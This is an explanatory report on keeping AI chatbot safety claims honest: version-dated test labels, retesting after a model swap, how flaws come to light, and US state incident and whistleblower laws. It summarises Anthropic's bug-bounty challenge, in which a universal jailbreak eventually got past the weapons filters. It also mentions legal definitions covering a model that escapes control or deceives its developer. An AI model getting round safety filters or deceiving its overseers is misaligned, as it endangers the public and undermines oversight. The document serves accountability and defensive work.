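| Nothing, as far as anyone knows | A small set every month and everything every six months | Expires six months after the test |

The clinic's label could also lapse automatically, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings. The clinic tested version 2.1 on 9 November 2026, and the label would expire six months later, on 9 May 2027, or earlier if anything in the first two rows changed. The website could compare the version number on the label with the one in use and hide the scores if they didn't match, so nobody would have to remove them by hand.

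The software firm also needs a record of each version that includes the exact model, the system instructions, the filter settings, fingerprints of the leaflets, the test results, and who approved the release. It should keep old versions too, so that if a patient complains in March about a reply from January, someone can find out which version of the chatbot gave it.

### Replacing the model behind the clinic's chatbot

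Suppose the provider announces that it will shut down the old model on 31 January 2027. The software firm builds version 2.2 around the provider's newer model and tests it on the same 400 questions. The new version gets 388 right, or 97%, four more than the old one, and the firm wants to switch that evening.

Version 2.2 fixed 12 of the old version's 16 mistakes and made eight new ones, which the totals don't show. Only these 20 questions help compare the two versions, because both got the same result on the other 380. If the versions were equally good, each of the 20 would be like a coin toss, and the new version would do better on 12 or more about a quarter of the time. The clinic therefore has little evidence that the new version is better.

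The firm also has a good reason not to release the new version. Two of the eight new mistakes were wrong doses, and the clinic's second pass mark allows none. The pharmacist finds that the new model tends to fill in missing details from memory when a leaflet is unclear. The firm changes the chatbot to copy the dosage section word for word and calls the result version 2.3. The whole test is then repeated, including the 300 misuse requests, with added dosage questions that the firm has never seen.

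Version 2.3 might still fail the test as the deadline approaches. The clinic should decide in advance what it would do then, since a manager with no working chatbot on 1 February will be tempted to lower the pass mark. The simplest plan is to launch without dosage answers and send those questions to a pharmacist. The clinic should note this on the new label and link to the old one so returning patients can see what changed.

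### How mistakes come to light

Users will run into some failures that no tester thought of, but few will report them. Suppose the clinic's chatbot gave a wrong dose every other day, a rate its test couldn't rule out. If one patient in 20 noticed and complained, the clinic would wait 40 days on average for the first complaint. The clinic deletes messages after 30 days, so by then the records of the earliest mistakes might be gone. A pharmacist who read 20 dosage replies a week would probably help more than a bigger "report a problem" button, although the clinic should have both.

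On the day the clinic confirms a wrong dose, it should stop the chatbot from answering dosage questions and correct the label. The clinic asks patients to leave out their names, so it may be unable to contact whoever received the wrong answer. In that case, it would have to put a notice on its website and at reception.

Companies can also pay people to look for flaws. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of filters meant to stop its model from helping with dangerous weapons. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get past the filters on every forbidden question, though Anthropic had offered up to $15,000 for one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version and invited the public to attack it. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight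 levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic published the result and paid the winners $55,000.

The earlier result was true of the prototype, but anyone who assumed it also applied to the new version would have been wrong within days. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the failure, and the case is a good reason to attach a version number to every safety claim. Rewards for reporting flaws also have limits. A company decides which flaws it will pay for, so a programme aimed at weapons would pay nothing for a report of a wrong dose. If participants have to keep quiet, the public may never learn what they found.

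Outsiders can tell when a document is missing, but they usually need an insider or a legally required report to find out that a published one is false.

### Incident deadlines, whistleblowers and penalties

California and New York both require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
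| Whistleblower protection | Specific rules for staff who assess or manage the most serious risks, as well as general employment law | General employment law |

If a developer discovered an incident on Monday 1 March 2027, New York would normally require a report by Thursday 4 March and California by 16 March. Three days is enough to warn officials, but an early report may be wrong about the cause. The best arrangement would be a short notice within 72 hours and a full account within 15 days. A developer that operates in both states could already do this by sending California a copy of its New York notice.

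The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadlines. California's includes a death or injury caused by stolen model weights or by a model that escapes control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Wrong doses given in separate conversations would probably not count, as with the two states' disclosure rules. California also lets members of the public report critical incidents. From 2027 it will publish an anonymised summary each year, which will show readers how common such incidents are but not which company's claims to doubt.

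Whistleblowers can report problems that a company would rather not disclose. California requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report inside the company, as does Illinois. It also bars developers from punishing employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the law. An engineer on another team who noticed that someone had backdated a test report would have to rely on general employment law. Contractors, who do a lot of testing, are also outside the special rules. Because the law is meant to expose false claims, these protections should extend to anyone who has evidence of one.

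Both states can fine a developer for a false statement about catastrophic risk, up to the same maximums as for other violations, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That exception is fair to a company whose careful test turned out to be wrong. It should be much harder to use for a company that left a claim on its website after learning it was out of date, which is another reason to put an expiry date on every result.

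Consumer-protection law covers ordinary claims about accuracy. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas accused Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises hospital patients' records, of misleading hospitals about the software's accuracy. The company had advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000. It denied wrongdoing but settled, and agreed to explain how it defines and calculates such figures. By the formula for a test with no failures, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support that claim with 95% confidence. It would have to repeat the check after any change that could affect the error rate.
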